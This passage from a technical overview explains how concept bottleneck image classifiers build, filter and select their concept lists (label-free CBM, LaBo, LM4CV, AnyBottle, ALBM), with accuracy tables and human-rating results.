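Yang and colleagues also asked people to check the concepts of models trained on the full data. For 20 classes in each dataset, they took the five concepts with the largest weights and had three annotators select the images that each concept described. The annotators saw either ten images of the class, to test whether the concept suits the class, or the ten images with the highest CLIP scores for the concept, to test whether the scores are accurate.

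| Weights start from | Images of the class that fit the concept | CLIP's top images that fit the concept |
|---|---|---|
| The language model | 24.0% | 14.1% |
| Random values | 14.1% | 20.2% |

When the weights start from the language model, the concepts with the largest weights suit the class better, even with full training data. Yun and colleagues found this kind of match missing when a classifier learned its weights freely. But the share of fitting images is low in every cell, and the second column casts doubt on the scores themselves. Annotators judged that, on average, fewer than two of the ten images CLIP ranked highest for one of LaBo's main concepts showed that concept.

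Yang and colleagues suggest that LaBo's concepts are harder for CLIP to recognise because they are more specific. For example, "feta cheese and kalamata olives" fits an image only if both foods are visible. The tiny CIFAR images were also hard to judge. On ImageNet, whose images are clearer, starting the weights from the language model improved both measures.

Training can also move weight to a concept from another class. One of the three largest weights for "horse" in a CIFAR-10 model was on "large bed in the back for carrying cargo", which describes a pickup truck.

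## Where the concept list comes from and how it is filtered

The early designs built on CLIP compile their concept lists automatically, starting from the class names, and then filter out unsuitable phrases. A bottleneck model can't use a feature that no phrase on its list describes, and a strange phrase on the list can turn up in any explanation. For example, the phrase about a pickup truck's cargo bed could count towards "horse" only because GPT-3 had put it on the list.

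### Sources of concepts

Yuksekgonul and colleagues look up each class name in ConceptNet and collect every concept linked to it by the relations HasA, IsA, PartOf, HasProperty or MadeOf. For example, a cat has "whiskers" and "sharp claws", a "bumper" is part of a truck, and a dog is a "canine". This gave 822 concepts for the 20 objects in COCO-Stuff but only 527 for the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, so some classes get far more concepts than others.

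Oikarinen and colleagues put three prompts to GPT-3 for each class, asking for:

1. the features that matter most for recognising it;
2. the things that people usually see near it;
3. the broader categories it belongs to, such as "fish" or "animal" for a tench, a freshwater fish.

Two worked examples precede each prompt to show GPT-3 the format. One lists "a pond", "a net" and "bait" among the things around a tench. For a scuba diver, GPT-3's answers to the first prompt included "a wet suit", "flippers" and "a diving tank". Because the answers vary from run to run, Oikarinen and colleagues run every prompt twice and merge the results.

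The second prompt, which is meant to elicit an object's surroundings, is the most debatable. It suits Places365, where the model has to recognise the surroundings themselves. When the model has to recognise an object, the prompt can lead it to rely on the background, such as the angler's net instead of the fish. Oikarinen and colleagues used only the first prompt for CUB.

Yang and colleagues collect much more text for LaBo. They use five prompts, which ask GPT-3 to describe what the class looks like and its appearance, colour, pattern and shape, and collect 500 sentences per class. This takes about five minutes and costs about $0.20 per class, or about $200 for ImageNet. For specialised datasets, they add the subject, such as "flower", after the class name. Without it, GPT-3 described the "bishop of llandaff", a dahlia, as a clergyman.

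A full sentence often contains several concepts, so Yang and colleagues used T5, a language model that converts one text into another, to split the sentences. They fine-tuned it on 500 sentences they had split by hand. From "The hen is brown and has a white chest", it should extract "brown" and "white chest".

Describing classes one at a time doesn't necessarily produce features that tell them apart. A description of a seal may mention whiskers and a sleek, wet body, which an otter also has. In *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) therefore also ask about groups of similar classes. For CIFAR-100, for example, they ask which visual features distinguish a beaver, dolphin, otter, seal and whale in a photo. Their CIFAR-100 concepts include "pouch on the abdomen of female kangaroos" and "long snout with sharp teeth".

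### The five filters of label-free CBM

The raw answers from GPT-3 contain duplicates, class names and phrases for things that no image shows. Oikarinen and colleagues remove these with five filters and illustrate the filters with a newly generated list for CIFAR-10.

| Filter | Deletes a concept if | Deleted for CIFAR-10 | Concepts left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | 177 |
| Length | It has more than 30 characters | "feline features (e.g., whiskers, ears)", "white spots on the fur (in some cases)", "legs with two toes pointing forward and two toes pointing backwar" | 174 |
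| Class names | Its similarity to a class name is above 0.85 | "car", "a car", "cars", "vehicle", "a plane", "a horse", "a cat", "a deer", "animal", "truck driver" | 164 |
| Duplicates | Its similarity to another concept on the list is above 0.9 | "the ocean", "a street", "4 wheels", "a gasoline station", "a food bowl", "a strong engine", "large, bulging eyes", "a large, muscular body", "a large boxy body", "a furry, four-legged animal" | 154 |
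| Presence in the images | Its five highest CLIP scores average less than 0.25 | "legs", "long legs", "a bit", "passengers", "a mechanic", "windows all around", "several seats inside" | 147 |
| Projection | Its neuron's cos-cubed similarity is below 0.45 | "a wheel", "a house", "a crew", "a bed", "a coffee mug" | 142 |

The second and third filters compare text embeddings. They combine cosine similarities from CLIP's text encoder and all-mpnet-base-v2, an encoder trained on sentences, so that the measure reflects both visual and verbal similarity. For example, they remove "the ocean" because "the sea" is already on the list, and "a street" because "a road" is.

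Only the fourth filter has a cutoff that varies by dataset: 0.25 for the two CIFAR datasets, 0.26 for CUB, and 0.28 for Places365 and ImageNet. CLIP gives lower scores to CIFAR's tiny images. Larger datasets also tend to have higher top-five averages, as expected when the top five come from more images. The fifth filter runs last, on the trained concept layer.

Oikarinen and colleagues chose the cutoffs by trial and error, and some of the deletions are questionable. The duplicate filter removes "a large, muscular body" and "a large boxy body" because they are too similar to "a large body". The first could describe a horse and the second a truck, but "a large body" fits both. The class-name filter removes "animal" because it is too close to "dog", although six of the ten classes are animals and the third prompt is meant to produce this kind of word.

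The fourth and fifth filters can delete concepts that the images do show. CIFAR-10 has thousands of pictures of horses and trucks, so legs and wheels are certainly present. The fourth filter deletes "legs" because CLIP responds weakly to the word, and the fifth deletes "a wheel" because the layer fails to copy CLIP's scores for it. These two filters therefore test how well CLIP and the backbone handle a phrase rather than whether the images show it.

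Filters also can't add a concept that the language model left out. Oikarinen and colleagues found that missing concepts caused some of their ImageNet model's errors, such as mistaking a barn spider for a European garden spider. They note that the difference between two snake species may lie in fine patterns that are hard to put into words, in which case no list of phrases would help.

### Keeping class names off the list

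A concept list that contains the class names defeats the purpose of the bottleneck. If "a cat" is one of the concepts, CLIP's score for this phrase is almost the same as its zero-shot classifier's score for the class "cat". The final layer can then put nearly all the weight for "cat" on this one concept. The resulting explanation only repeats the prediction, and the features that identify the cat stay hidden in the embedding, as they would in a black box.

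A concept that names the class is useful in training because CLIP recognises names much better than descriptions. In a test by Yan and colleagues, CLIP without further training identified 57.9% of car models from their names but only 5.4% from descriptive attributes. For flowers, the figures were 60.2% and 9.8%.

Yang and colleagues use two rules to remove class names from LaBo's concepts, and they check every concept against all the class names in the dataset:

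- If a concept contains a class name, they replace the name with the general subject of the dataset. "Leaves of the orange dahlia are long and narrow" becomes "leaves of the flower are long and narrow".
- If a concept contains all the words of a longer class name in a different order, they delete it. An example is "a cake made of carrot" for the class "carrot cake".

These rules match words, so they miss synonyms and partial names. A search for "automobile" doesn't find "a car", but label-free CBM's embedding filter catches it. In LaBo's flower model, two of the three largest weights for the class "barbeton daisy" were on "member of the daisy family" and on a concept that wrongly gives the flower's scientific name as *Taraxacum officinale*, which is the dandelion. A photograph doesn't show a plant's family or Latin name, so CLIP can score such phrases only by how strongly it associates the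 words with the flower's appearance.

The embedding filter also misses some concepts. The label-free ImageNet model kept "a poodle", although toy poodles and miniature poodles are separate ImageNet classes. This concept can't distinguish the two classes, but it allows an explanation that identifies a dog as some kind of poodle without naming any visible feature. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) uses a stricter text search that discards every concept containing a class name.

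With 16 training images per class, LaBo's accuracy rose on all five datasets tested when Yang and colleagues left class names in the concepts. The gain ranged from 0.03 percentage points on human actions to 1.8 on food. A developer who looked only at accuracy would therefore keep the class names, even though they make the explanations worse.

### How much the list affects accuracy

Oikarinen and colleagues retrained label-free CBM with one filter switched off at a time.

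| Filters | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 concepts | ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 86.26% | 142 | 71.89% | 4,380 |
| Without length | 86.55% | 146 | 71.88% | 5,347 |
| Without class names | 86.74% | 148 | 71.93% | 4,671 |
| Without duplicates | 86.42% | 151 | 70.90% | 6,515 |
| Without presence in the images | 86.41% | 147 | 71.92% | 4,478 |
| Without projection | 86.33% | 147 | 71.88% | 4,462 |
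| None | 86.56% | 177 | – | 9,087 |

Removing any one filter raises CIFAR-10 accuracy slightly, with the largest gain when class names stay on the list. On ImageNet, accuracy stays within 0.04 points of the model with all filters, except when the duplicate filter is removed. Oikarinen and colleagues suspect that their optimiser worked poorly with that model's 6,515 concepts, because they couldn't make the model as sparse as the others. They didn't have enough memory to train an ImageNet model on all 9,087 concepts.

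Oikarinen and colleagues filter the concepts to save computation and make the model easier to understand, not to raise accuracy. For example, with filters, the CIFAR-10 model's largest weights for "automobile" are on four wheels and a steering wheel. The unfiltered model is 0.3 points more accurate, but its three largest weights are on "cars", "car" and "a car", and it gives a small positive weight to the unrelated concept "bed".

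Replacing GPT-3 with ConceptNet also made little difference on four of the five datasets.

| Source of the list | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CUB | Places365 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 86.40% | 65.13% | 74.31% | 43.68% | 71.95% |
| ConceptNet | 86.30% | 63.62% | 2.19% | 42.49% | 71.52% |

ConceptNet mainly covers common single words. For longer names, Oikarinen and colleagues looked up each word separately, so "great white shark" brought in concepts for "great", "white" and "shark". This added irrelevant concepts, but ImageNet accuracy fell by only 0.4 points.

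The method failed on CUB, where ConceptNet has nothing for names like "Groove billed Ani". Its 2.2% accuracy suggests that the list was nearly empty, not just poor. Yan and colleagues got 2.4% on CUB with four phrases made of random English words. With 512 such phrases they reached 64.8%, close to the 67.6% they got with 512 attributes written by GPT-3. With a long list, the final layer can recover most of the information needed for classification from the embedding, whatever the phrases mean.

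The source of the list matters more when there are few training images. Yang and colleagues built LaBo models for ImageNet from the output of four sizes of GPT-3 and from two human-written sources, Wikipedia and WordNet (a database of English words with short definitions).

| Source of the list | 1-shot | 4-shot | 16-shot | Full data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 175 billion parameters | 51.1% | 62.9% | 72.6% | 84.0% |
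| GPT-3, 13 billion | 45.8% | 60.4% | 71.7% | 84.0% |
| GPT-3, 6.7 billion | 44.6% | 60.2% | 71.7% | 83.9% |
| GPT-3, 2.7 billion | 43.1% | 61.0% | 72.4% | 84.0% |
| Wikipedia | 48.8% | 63.0% | 73.1% | 84.1% |
| WordNet | 49.4% | 64.1% | 73.4% | 83.9% |

The largest GPT-3 leads the smallest by eight points with one image per class, when LaBo relies most on its starting weights. With the full data, all six sources are within about 0.2 points of each other.

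Concepts from WordNet give higher accuracy than those from the largest GPT-3 at 4 and 16 shots. Yang and colleagues attribute this to concepts that nearly repeat the class names. When they plotted CLIP's text embeddings in two dimensions, the main concepts from WordNet and Wikipedia overlapped more with the class names than GPT-3's did. Such concepts would raise accuracy but explain little. However, this explanation doesn't fit the 1-shot results. Near-copies of the class names should help most at 1 shot, but WordNet and Wikipedia both do worse there than the largest GPT-3.

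On ImageNet, human raters judged that GPT-3's concepts described their classes better than concepts from WordNet or Wikipedia did. They also judged that the images CLIP ranked highest for a concept were more likely to show it when the concept came from GPT-3. Accuracy with full data did not show these differences. Across all eleven datasets, raters marked 4.8% of LaBo's main concepts as non-visual, 8.0% as nonsensical and 10.2% as containing words they didn't know.

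Accuracy does become informative when the list is very short, because each concept then has to carry useful information about the class. Yan and colleagues tried different prompts for CUB and kept only eight phrases from each list. Three reasonable prompts gave accuracies between 30.4% and 32.7%. Asking for "useless" visual features gave 19.6%, and asking for random ones gave 5.9%.

### Lists built in 2025 and 2026

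Many recent designs reuse the prompts of label-free CBM with a newer language model. *Hierarchical, Interpretable, Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Model* (2026) first uses GPT-4 to group the classes into broader categories. It then applies the prompts about features and surroundings to the classes and the categories separately, which gives one concept list for each level.

In *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, Shi, Yan and colleagues (2026) run each of the three prompts twice per class on OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. They set the temperature, which controls how much the answers vary, to 0.7. They apply only the first three filters, with the same cutoffs as label-free CBM. On CIFAR-100, this reduced the average number of concepts per class from 26.4 to 17.5.

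They also repeated the whole procedure five times on CIFAR-100 to see how much the lists varied. For each pair of lists, they matched concepts with a similarity above 0.75, then divided the number of matches by the number of distinct concepts across both lists. The average was 0.48, which means that about 65% of the concepts on each list have a counterpart on the other if the lists are equally long.

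This variation doesn't necessarily affect accuracy. When Oikarinen and colleagues generated a second list for ImageNet, accuracy was 71.89%, compared with 71.95% for the original. The two models could still use considerably different concepts and weights for individual predictions, so any explanation a user reads is one of several that the same procedure could have produced. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't record a random seed for their original lists, so nobody can regenerate them exactly.

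For images from datasets the model wasn't trained on, Shi and colleagues use a fixed list of 15,000 general concepts instead. On CIFAR-10, the model reached 95.3% accuracy, close to the 96.2% of CLIP's zero-shot classifier. On CUB, it reached 36.3%, compared with CLIP's 62.3%. Shi and colleagues suggest the general list may lack the attributes that distinguish bird species.

Concept lists from different language models are not interchangeable either. *Flexible Concept Bottleneck Model* (Du, Dou and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that can switch to a new list without retraining. A small network takes a concept's text embedding and outputs that concept's weight for every class, so it can also produce weights for concepts that were not in its training list. Du and colleagues trained the model on GPT-3's concepts, then replaced the entire list with one that DeepSeek-V3 or GPT-4o generated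 from the same prompts. The table shows accuracy with a CLIP ViT-L/14 backbone.

| List | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CUB | Places365 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (used in training) | 97.2% | 83.6% | 80.5% | 51.4% | 80.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 94.9% | 62.3% | 23.1% | 37.2% | 51.7% |
| GPT-4o | 94.2% | 59.7% | 28.7% | 35.7% | 50.6% |

These losses may arise because the small network assigns poor weights to unfamiliar phrases, so they don't show that the newer lists are worse. Du and colleagues report that the model adapts well after one more pass through the training data. But they also found that DeepSeek-V3's concepts for CUB didn't include "blue" at all, and the model misclassified an indigo bunting, a bright blue bird that it had recognised with the original list.

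Other designs ask the language model for different kinds of concepts. *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025) has GPT-4o combine parts of an object with attributes, so that each concept is tied to a place in the image. Such combinations can work poorly. In an earlier experiment, Yan and colleagues had ChatGPT name the body parts of birds along with possible colours and shapes, and combined these into 440 phrases such as "red round wings". With 32 concepts chosen from this list, accuracy on CUB was 47.5%, compared with 60.3% for 32 concepts from GPT-3's descriptions of the species.

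Some newer methods also use the images. *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (2026) gives a language model a list of banned phrases and asks it for 25 candidate concepts per class at a time. It filters the candidates by their wording, then compares the remaining ones with the average CLIP embedding of up to 100 images of the class. It removes near-duplicates and ranks concepts that match the images higher. It repeats this process for up to 15 rounds, skipping the CLIP step in the last five, to collect 25 concepts.

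PCBM-ReD uses a vision-language model to describe actual training images. Gong and colleagues chose this approach partly because language models given only the class name often list things a photograph can't show, such as the taste of a food. They also instruct the language model that rates the phrases to give low scores to shortcuts such as descriptions of the background, which label-free CBM uses its second prompt to collect.

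In *Mitigating Bias in Concept Bottleneck Models for Fair and Interpretable Image Classification*, Tong, Salaun and colleagues (2026) encountered another limit of filtering by name when they tried to reduce gender bias. Their model recognises 200 activities, such as frying or pedalling, in photographs of people. They generated concepts using GPT-3 with label-free CBM's prompts, and 1,976 remained after the first three filters. Most of the examples they print are objects or places, such as "kettle", "soccer ball" and "makeup brush", and few describe what a person is doing.

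Tong and colleagues tried two ways of finding concepts associated with gender. They asked a language model to rate each concept, and they trained a model to predict gender from the concept scores and selected the concepts with the largest weights. Removing the concepts that either method found did little to reduce the bias. When they retrained the classifier without those concepts, it picked up information about gender from the scores of the remaining concepts.

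## Choosing a small set of concepts

Filters remove unsuitable phrases but can still leave far too many concepts for a person to read. LaBo uses GPT-3 to generate 500 sentences per class, or half a million for ImageNet. Selection methods compare the candidates with one another and keep a subset that works well together.

### LaBo's selection rule

Yang and colleagues choose a fixed number of concepts for each class, 50 by default, from the phrases that GPT-3 generated for that class. They rate possible subsets on discriminability and coverage.

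A concept has high discriminability if CLIP associates it with few classes. To measure this, Yang and colleagues average CLIP's score for the concept over the training images of each class, then divide each average by the sum of all the averages. This gives each class k a share p_k, and the shares sum to 1. The discriminability of concept c is the negative entropy of these shares:

D(c) = p_1 log p_1 + … + p_K log p_K

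D is 0 if one class has the entire share, and −log K if all K classes have equal shares.

Coverage is high if every candidate phrase, chosen or not, resembles at least one chosen concept. Each candidate contributes its largest cosine similarity to any chosen concept, computed from CLIP's text embeddings, and the coverage is the sum of these contributions. The value of a subset C is then

F(C) = α × (sum of D over the concepts in C) + β × (coverage of C)

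where α and β set the importance of the two parts.

There are more than 10⁶⁹ ways to choose 50 concepts from 500, so nobody can compute F for all of them. Yang and colleagues instead use a greedy search, which starts with no concepts and repeatedly adds the one that gives the highest F until the class has 50.

For example, suppose we need to choose two concepts for a class from three candidates, with α = β = 1. The candidates are (a) "red head" (D = −0.30), (b) "bright red head" (D = −0.35) and (c) "white wing patches" (D = −0.70). The similarity is 0.95 between a and b, 0.40 between a and c, and 0.42 between b and c.

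| Subset | Sum of D | Coverage | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | −0.30 | 1 + 0.95 + 0.40 = 2.35 | 2.05 |
| b | −0.35 | 0.95 + 1 + 0.42 = 2.37 | 2.02 |
| c | −0.70 | 0.40 + 0.42 + 1 = 1.82 | 1.12 |
| a and b | −0.65 | 1 + 1 + 0.42 = 2.42 | 1.77 |
| a and c | −1.00 | 1 + 0.95 + 1 = 2.95 | 1.95 |

The greedy search selects "red head" first and then "white wing patches". "Bright red head" is more discriminative than "white wing patches", but it adds almost no coverage once "red head" is in the subset.

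This pattern of diminishing returns makes F submodular. A function is submodular if adding an item to a set raises the function's value by at least as much as adding the same item to any larger set that contains the first. In the example, adding b to the empty set raises F by 2.02, while adding it to {a} lowers F by 0.28.

If a submodular F is also monotone (adding an item never lowers its value) and is 0 for the empty set, the greedy search is guaranteed to reach at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible value.

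F as written is not monotone, although Yang and colleagues describe it that way. D is never positive, so adding a concept can lower the total, as when F fell from 2.05 to 1.95 in the example. Adding log K to every D fixes this. The shifted D is never negative and is 0 for a concept that fits all classes equally. Since all subsets of the same size gain the same amount, the shift changes neither the best subset nor any step of the greedy search. The guarantee then applies to the shifted function.

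Real CLIP scores would give D values much closer together than those in the example. If a concept has an average score of 0.26 for one class and 0.22 for another, and there are only these two classes, the shares are 0.54 and 0.46. D is then −0.690, barely above the −0.693 of a concept that fits both equally. Such small differences in D probably explain why Yang and colleagues tuned α to 10 million or 100 million, while β was between 0 and 15. In some models, including the one for CIFAR-100 with full data, β was 0, so coverage did not affect the selection.

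### How much selection improves accuracy

Yang and colleagues compared their rule with simpler ones, always keeping 50 concepts per class. The table gives mean accuracy over eleven datasets.

| Selection | 1-shot | 4-shot | 16-shot | Full data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminability and coverage | 63.0% | 71.9% | 79.1% | 85.7% |
| Discriminability only | 61.0% | 70.9% | 77.9% | 85.3% |
| Coverage only | 59.7% | 70.8% | 78.9% | 85.6% |
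| Random | 59.2% | 70.4% | 78.3% | 85.1% |
| Highest similarity to the class | 54.6% | 67.2% | 77.3% | 84.9% |

The full rule beats random selection by 3.8 points with one image per class but by only 0.6 with all the data. With more images, the model can learn useful weights for almost any list of concepts of this size.

Choosing the concepts with the highest CLIP scores for a class works worse than choosing at random, probably because those concepts resemble one another and also fit similar classes. For example, "has feathers" may match every photograph of a woodpecker, but it also matches every other bird.

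The number of concepts has a larger effect than the selection rule. These results all use the full rule:

| Concepts per class | 1-shot | 4-shot | 16-shot | Full data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.9% | 61.8% | 69.6% | 79.0% |
| 5 | 52.5% | 67.2% | 75.6% | 83.8% |
| 10 | 58.0% | 69.9% | 77.4% | 84.7% |
| 25 | 61.7% | 71.4% | 79.0% | 85.3% |
| 50 | 63.0% | 71.9% | 79.1% | 85.7% |

With the full data, using only a tenth of the concepts lowers accuracy by less than two points. Across the two tables, 25 selected concepts per class do at least as well as 50 random ones at every number of shots shown, so good selection roughly halves the number of concepts needed.

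These averages cover concept lists of very different sizes. One concept per class means 10 concepts for CIFAR-10 but 1,000 for ImageNet, which is more than the embedding's 768 dimensions.

### Whether people recognise the selected concepts

Human ratings of LaBo's main concepts give less support to the selection rule. Factuality, the share of a class's images that fit the concept, was only slightly higher with the full method than with random selection (24.0% versus 22.8%). Groundability, the share of CLIP's top-ranked images for a concept that fit it, was lower with the full method (14.1% versus 22.5%).

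Random selection gave higher groundability than the full method on all of the ten datasets that Yang and colleagues list separately, except skin lesions. The gap was widest for human actions (29.9% with random selection and 8.1% with the full method) and CIFAR-10 (23.1% and 5.7%). They write that the full method did better on both measures on ImageNet, the eleventh dataset. However, if the overall figures are plain averages, groundability on ImageNet works out to about 35% with the full method and 38% with random selection.

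Factuality shows no such pattern. The full method did better on five of the ten datasets and worse on the other five.

The measure itself can give low scores to the specific concepts that the rule favours, so CLIP's trouble with them may not be the only cause. If only four images in a dataset show "feta cheese and kalamata olives", groundability can't exceed 40%, even if CLIP ranks those four first.

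Discriminability depends entirely on CLIP's scores, so the rule can select concepts that CLIP associates with the right class but doesn't recognise in images. For example, a phrase can separate frogs from other animals because it often appears near the word "frog" in captions. Annotators marked 4.8% of the main concepts as non-visual with the full method and 5.6% with random selection, so selection doesn't fill the list with obviously unsuitable phrases. The more common problem seems to be phrases that could describe a picture but don't describe the pictures CLIP matches to them.

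The ratings are noisy. Pairs of annotators agreed about 70% of the time, which is low given that they left most images unselected and so would often have agreed by chance. Still, random noise is unlikely to put the same method ahead on nine of ten datasets.

### Learning the vectors before choosing the words

LaBo always needs at least one concept per class, or 200 for the bird species in CUB. Yan and colleagues look for a much smaller set that serves all classes together. Their learning-to-search method, which later papers call LM4CV, reverses the usual order by first learning which directions in the embedding space are useful and then looking for phrases that match them:

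1. Create M vectors with random starting values, where M is the desired number of concepts.
2. Use the vectors as temporary concept vectors and train them together with a linear final layer to predict the class.
3. During this training, penalise vectors that move too far from the text embeddings of the candidate phrases.
4. Replace each vector with the candidate phrase whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity to it, skipping phrases that are already taken.
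5. Retrain the final layer on CLIP's scores for the chosen phrases.

The penalty in the third step is needed because the most useful vectors for the task might not resemble any phrase. Its size depends on the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how unusual a vector e is compared with a group of vectors:

distance(e) = √((e − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (e − μ))

Here μ is the mean of the candidates' text embeddings and S is their covariance matrix, which records how widely they spread in each direction. If the embeddings have a standard deviation of 0.1 in one direction and 0.01 in another, a vector that differs from the mean by 0.05 is half a standard deviation away in the first direction but five in the second. The penalty therefore lets vectors move further from the mean in directions where the phrases differ more. It keeps vectors near the phrases as a group, but a vector may still be far from every individual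 phrase.

Yan and colleagues compared this method with four others, using the same candidates and CLIP's ViT-B/32 encoder.

| Selection | CUB, 8 concepts | CUB, 16 | CUB, 32 | CIFAR-100, 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning to search | 31.7% | 48.6% | 60.3% | 66.3% |
| K-means clustering | 16.8% | 21.0% | 32.8% | 64.4% |
| Random | 7.0% | 26.0% | 40.6% | 64.3% |
| Singular value decomposition | 6.5% | 20.0% | 35.8% | 65.0% |
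| Highest average CLIP score | 4.7% | 9.7% | 18.0% | 62.8% |

K-means groups the text embeddings into clusters, and the phrase nearest each cluster's centre becomes a concept. Singular value decomposition finds the main directions in which the embeddings vary. Both are meant to produce a varied list without using the class labels, but with 32 concepts on CUB both do worse than random selection. Yan and colleagues conclude that a short list needs phrases that distinguish the classes rather than phrases that differ from one another.

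On CIFAR-100, 32 concepts chosen at random come within two points of the accuracy of the learned ones. CIFAR-100 mixes whales, chairs and tractors, so almost any varied list of concepts separates many of its classes. Bird species differ in smaller details, so the choice of concepts matters much more for them.

When the list is longer, choosing varied concepts can be enough. Gong and colleagues' PCBM-ReD selects the phrases that best reconstruct the image embeddings, without using class labels. This was more accurate than random selection or k-means. A list of 50 concepts gave reasonable accuracy, and the number needed did not depend on the number of classes.

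With 32 concepts on CUB, the penalty raised accuracy from 55.9% to 60.3%. But with 8 or 16 concepts, accuracy was slightly higher without it, and the table's figures for those sizes come from models trained without the penalty.

LM4CV's concepts also gave higher accuracy than LaBo's lists of the same length when Yan and colleagues trained the same kind of linear classifier on both. LM4CV reached 63.9% against LaBo's 60.9% with 200 concepts on CUB, and 87.3% against 81.0% with 102 concepts for flowers. A better backbone raised accuracy more. With 32 concepts on CUB, accuracy rose from 60.3% with ViT-B/32 to 75.0% with ViT-L/14, and to 82.6% with a larger open-source version of CLIP.

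A list of 32 phrases is short enough to read in full, so its flaws are easy to see. Six of the 32 phrases for CUB mention a white throat, including "distinctive white throat" and "distinctive white throat patch". The method never picks the same phrase twice, but it can pick near-duplicates. Another phrase begins with "male mallards", which names one of the 200 species the model has to predict.

People judged the learned concepts to be only modestly better than random ones. Yan and colleagues showed workers 100 pairs of lists for CIFAR-10, each comparing the four learned concepts with four drawn at random from the same pool. Workers preferred the learned list in 31.6% of judgments and the random list in 19.0%, and called the rest a tie.

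### Selecting concepts that reproduce a black-box classifier

AnyBottle, a method from October 2026, uses a trained black-box classifier to decide which concepts are missing. Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *ANYBOTTLE*, take their concepts from a sparse autoencoder instead of a text list. It has 8,192 unnamed directions, learned from the embeddings of image patches. The teacher is a small neural network trained to predict the class from the same frozen backbone. The selection then works in rounds:

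1. Fit the concepts chosen so far to the teacher's class scores by least squares. The part they can't reproduce is the residual.
2. Take the images with the largest residuals and find the patches that influence the teacher but not the current concept model.
3. Make a shortlist of concepts that are active on those patches.
4. Add the concept from the shortlist that best matches the residual.
5. Retrain a linear classifier on the chosen concepts. Stop if its accuracy is close enough to the teacher's or no longer improves, and otherwise start the next round.

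This is a form of matching pursuit, the technique that PCBM-ReD uses to decompose each image. But AnyBottle applies it once to the whole dataset and reconstructs the teacher's predictions instead of the embeddings. In one round on a dataset of everyday objects, it added a concept for toothed chains, which improved recognition of chainsaws.

Across six image datasets, AnyBottle needed 145 concepts on average, and its balanced accuracy, which gives every class equal weight, was 0.4 points below the teacher's. The table compares AnyBottle with random selection of concepts from the same pool. A positive gap means the concept model was more accurate than the teacher.

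| Dataset | AnyBottle, concepts | AnyBottle, gap to teacher | Random, concepts | Random, gap to teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette (10 everyday objects) | 34 | +0.3 | 185 | +0.2 |
| Dogs-10 | 37 | −1.8 | 129 | −1.4 |
| Machines-15 | 110 | +0.3 | 265 | +0.4 |
| Mixed-20 (animals and machines) | 76 | −0.3 | 150 | −0.9 |
| Flowers-102 | 166 | +1.1 | 231 | +1.0 |
| ISIC-7 (skin lesions) | 447 | −2.2 | 428 | −11.7 |

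On the first five datasets, random selection is about as accurate as careful selection but needs more than twice as many concepts on average. Careful selection greatly improves accuracy only on skin lesions. This is similar to LaBo's results with full data, where selection mainly shortened the list of concepts.

AnyBottle can use fewer concepts on easy images because of the order in which it discovers them. Stammer and colleagues train the final version of the classifier with nested dropout. At each training step, they draw a random number l and set every concept after the first l to zero, so the classifier learns to predict from any number of leading concepts. For a new image, the classifier goes through the concepts in order and stops when its confidence in one class passes a threshold, such as 90%.

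The model's confidence passed 90% after two active concepts for a picture of a gorilla and after three for a boxer dog. For a harder picture of a polar bear, the model needed five concepts to pass 50% and 14 to reach 95%. Shorter explanations are easier to check, but the model can stop early on an image that it confidently misclassifies.

The concepts come from an autoencoder, so they need to be named afterwards. Stammer and colleagues use an automated agent that proposes a name and tests it on generated or edited images. For example, it can change an object's colour to see whether the concept responds to colour or to shape. This is practical for a few dozen directions but would not be for all 8,192. They recommend that a person also check the names.

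If the teacher relies on a misleading cue, AnyBottle will select a concept for that cue, so a concept that agrees with the teacher may still be inappropriate. One of its concepts for skin lesions was "thin dark body hairs on pale skin", which doesn't describe a lesion. A dermatologist could at least notice this concept in a short list.

Du and colleagues select concepts through the weights, using a modified sparsemax, a function like softmax but able to set weights to exactly zero. Training also adjusts a temperature that controls how many concepts remain.

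### Shared and class-specific concepts

LaBo selects its concepts class by class, but its final layer gives every class a weight for every concept. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Attribute-formed Class-specific Concept Space* that sharing concepts across classes encourages models to rely on misleading cues, such as recognising a tiger by the jungle around it. Their model, ALBM, restricts each class to its own concepts.

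ALBM first compiles one list of attributes for the whole dataset, such as size, head and beak for birds. A language model then describes every class on every attribute, for example "dark grey" for the colour of a sooty albatross. If s_kj(x) is the score of image x for the description of class k on attribute j, the class score is

z_k(x) = w_k1 s_k1(x) + w_k2 s_k2(x) + …

With 37 attributes for CUB, each species has 37 weights, compared with 10,000 in LaBo's default model. This restricts the smaller model, because it can no longer use descriptions of the other 199 species to identify a given one.

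Zhang and colleagues trained on half of the classes in each dataset, with 16 images per class and CLIP's ViT-L/14 encoder. ALBM was more accurate than LaBo on six of the eight datasets with results for both, including CUB, where it reached 91.9% against LaBo's 76.9%. But ALBM also learns prompts that make the image encoder produce a separate embedding for each attribute. These prompts raised its average accuracy from 74.0% to 77.2%, so the comparison with LaBo doesn't isolate the effect of class-specific concepts.

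The common attribute list also lets ALBM add classes without new training images. A language model describes the new class using the same attributes, and ALBM sets the new class's weights to an average of the existing classes' weights, with similar classes counting more. Without the prompts, learning the weights raised average accuracy on the training classes from 54.2% to 74.0%, but accuracy on new classes rose only from 55.2% to 57.5%. On CUB, the complete model recognised 27.8% of images of new species.

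Giving each class its own concepts doesn't guarantee that the concepts describe what is visible. For the aircraft class 707-320, one of the three concepts with the largest weights mentions "the 707-320B and 707-320C", which nearly repeats the class name. For baby back ribs, one is about side dishes such as coleslaw, the kind of context that Zhang and colleagues wanted to exclude.

Separate lists also repeat themselves. If 40 bird species have a black beak, the model may contain 40 versions of the same concept, and a person who corrects one of them leaves the other 39 unchanged. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Partially Shared Concept Bottleneck Models*, propose a compromise called PS-CBM, which merges concepts that behave alike and keeps a limited number specific to one class:

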